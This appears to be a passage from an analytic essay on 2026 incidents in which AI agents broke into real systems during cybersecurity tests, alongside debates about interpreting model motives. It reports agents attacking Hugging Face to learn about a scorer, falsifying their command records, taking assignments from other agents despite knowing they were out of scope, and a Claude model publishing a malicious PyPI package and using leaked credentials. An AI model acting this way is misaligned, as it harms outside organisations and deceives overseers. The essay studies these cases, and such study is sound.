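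The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to check their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up this check. The agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist, and many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

The investigators inferred these motives mainly from the agents' written reasoning. They had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and mark every reason it found:

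| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI model also classified the agents by main motive, with about 60% seeking the scorer and about 30% seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might look for an earlier attempt to see its answer or how it was scored. The Decoder, summarizing OpenAI's earlier report, had said that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

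Hugging Face lost the same data in either case, but the two motives support different forecasts. An agent looking for solutions might stop once it had one, while an agent trying to fool a scorer would have reason to attack any system that might reveal how the scorer works, including its developer's. Keeping answers secret would address the first motive, but removing impossible tasks and telling agents exactly how they will be scored would do more to address the second. If the agents mainly wanted to help each other, keeping them apart would matter more. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they so readily took assignments from one another.

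The two explanations from the shutdown tests fit this case poorly. Self-preservation would not explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks or end their runs early. One agent with a large budget left agreed to end its run to get information for the others, writing "Sacrifice rational." But it already expected the scorer to reject its work, which weakens this as evidence of selflessness.

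Ambiguous instructions don't explain the attack either. OpenAI clearly told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One explained why it carried on anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A few considered alerting a person, but none tried.

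Some agents also falsified their own records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records showed an agent appearing to run one command while running another. Whenever the agents explained this in their reasoning, they said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Investigators face the same immediate problem either way, because a false record can also mislead people. But a system that falsifies records only to pass a test may behave differently, at least after the test, from one that is trying to escape human control.

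The investigation could not establish which forecast was right. Almost all the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the investigators couldn't run it to see what it would do in other situations. OpenAI had also limited the investigation to seven questions, none of which covered how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which they warn may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

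People who agree on what happened can still disagree about what to learn from it. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the case a containment story more than an attacker story, because the main failure was that OpenAI did not isolate its agents. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". Both can be right, since better isolation would have protected Hugging Face even if the agents' behavior is a sign of worse to come. We can hold OpenAI responsible for isolating the agents without knowing what they wanted. Whether OpenAI's training was also at fault depends more on what made them behave as they did.

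### Claude and the supposedly simulated internet

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth. The models had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic first said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) withdrew this explanation and said that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

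The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model planned to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, tried many email providers, and eventually published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

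In both of Anthropic's accounts, the model was trying to retrieve the flag, but the accounts differ about what else mattered to it. In the July account, the model would have avoided harming real people but had a false belief about where it was. In the September account, it read the evidence in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly. Bellot and colleagues showed that knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict its behavior if we don't know its beliefs.

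Anthropic tested the difference by going back to points in the record, changing what the model saw, and running it again. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. This counts against the July account, because a model that held back only from real targets should have acted less often as it came to think the target was real.

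But the flag was not the only thing that affected the model's behavior. When the output included an explicit statement that the model was connected to the live internet, the model never continued the upload by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The model tended to continue unless the evidence was unmistakable or it had just been reminded of the task's scope, and we can report this tendency without deciding what the model really believed.

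Other evidence suggests that its statements were unreliable. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told its answer was a private note that the operators wouldn't read. This could mean the model was hiding something, or only that its answers depended on how Anthropic asked. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, no attempt to conceal its actions, and no goal beyond the task.

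The other models had different dispositions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realized that its targets were real. Its stopping may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the record.

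The organizations' losses were the same under the July and September accounts, but Anthropic's view of the remedy changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, for which the obvious remedy is to isolate the tests properly. In September it still wanted better isolation, but it also treated the models' behavior as misaligned and said Claude should behave well even when other protections fail. This puts more of the blame on Anthropic's own training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so correcting the mistake in Anthropic's setup would not have prevented those actions.

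The forecast is still uncertain. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always said first that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so we can't infer from the result what they would do in real ones.

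### What chimpanzees can teach about AI motives

A year before Anthropic withdrew its explanation, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warned researchers against reading too much into what models say. The paper, by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

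A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to express something new. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything another chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was a 16-sign jumble of requests for an orange.

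Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar weaknesses. Many claims rest on striking anecdotes, studies often lack a comparison that could rule out a simpler explanation, and researchers rarely say in advance what would count as scheming. They also think researchers use words for mental states too freely. One study found that models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use, and concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

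Summerfield and colleagues object to the shutdown tests on the grounds that contradictory instructions would make a model waver on any subject. Suppose a user tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. If the model sometimes recommends the first and sometimes the second, nobody would call the inconsistency a threat to humanity. Summerfield and colleagues say that many findings about scheming are formally equivalent to this example.

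This is a good objection to inferring a survival drive from the original tests, and DeepMind's experiments provided the sort of comparison the critics wanted. It is a weaker objection to worrying about the behavior, because a model that wavers about shutdown may leave a dangerous machine running, even if it also wavers about harmless choices such as dessert.

They also criticize studies that place a model in an elaborate story where blackmail or sabotage is the easiest way to succeed. Such a study shows that the model can behave badly, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. The 2026 incidents are stronger evidence here, because nobody designed them to produce a break-in and the victims were real. But the conditions were still unusual, since people had told the models to hack something, switched off some of the usual safeguards, and in many cases set impossible tasks.

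Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model able to scheme is risky even if it has no tendency to do so. But they consider this a lesser risk, because "if models are fully compliant, you can tell them what to do." The models in the 2026 incidents were not fully compliant. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that their instructions didn't allow it, and Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder about scope after three turns. This doesn't establish that the models were scheming.

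The warning about mental language applies to excuses as well as accusations. "Claude believed it was in a simulation" attributes a mental state to the model, just as "Claude wanted to escape" does. Anthropic made the more charitable mistake in July and corrected it with experiments that compared what the model did under different conditions, as Summerfield and colleagues recommend.

### Playing a part with real consequences

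Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor. An actor who plays a gangster may threaten people on stage, but this tells us little about what the actor wants or how they will behave at home. The comparison draws on *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which describes a chatbot as playing whatever character fits the conversation so far.

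Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's character to the object in a game of 20 questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot can answer every question without picking one, as long as each answer fits the earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then has the chatbot regenerate its answer, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the model likewise never commits to one character but keeps many possible, with no true self that has its own goals behind them.

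On this view, a model may resist shutdown because its training data includes many stories about machines that do. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated which training texts most affected an early AI assistant's answers when it seemed to play a misaligned AI. For the larger models studied, these were mostly science fiction, often about machines that wanted to survive, and articles about the risks of powerful AI. The results support the idea that the assistant was imitating such texts, though they concern a much older model that was only producing text.

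Shanahan and colleagues don't find role play reassuring. If a model can affect the world through its user or through tools such as email, they write, the distinction between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". Mythos 5 is a clear example because it said that it was taking part in an exercise, but the systems that installed its package were real.

Role play still matters for the forecast, because a model playing a part may stop the behavior when the conversation calls for a different part. The same question arises in research on "peer preservation", where models act to keep other models from being shut down. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California found more of this behavior when models knew that other models existed. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the way humans protect each other, or may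 have a general aversion to harming other agents, perhaps even "something resembling AI solidarity". Changing the stories in the training data might help if the models are copying people, but a more general aversion would probably show up even in situations unlike any story.

The theory may also fit newer systems less well. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They also note that a chatbot could commit to an object in 20 questions by writing it down where the player can't see it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something similar with their plans. They gave themselves names, posted assignments on the message board, and kept at the same projects for days. The agent that started the board passed its work on to another agent with a larger budget. When a role lasts this long and can pass from one agent to another,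 predicting that the agents will keep playing it is much the same as predicting that they will keep pursuing the goal.
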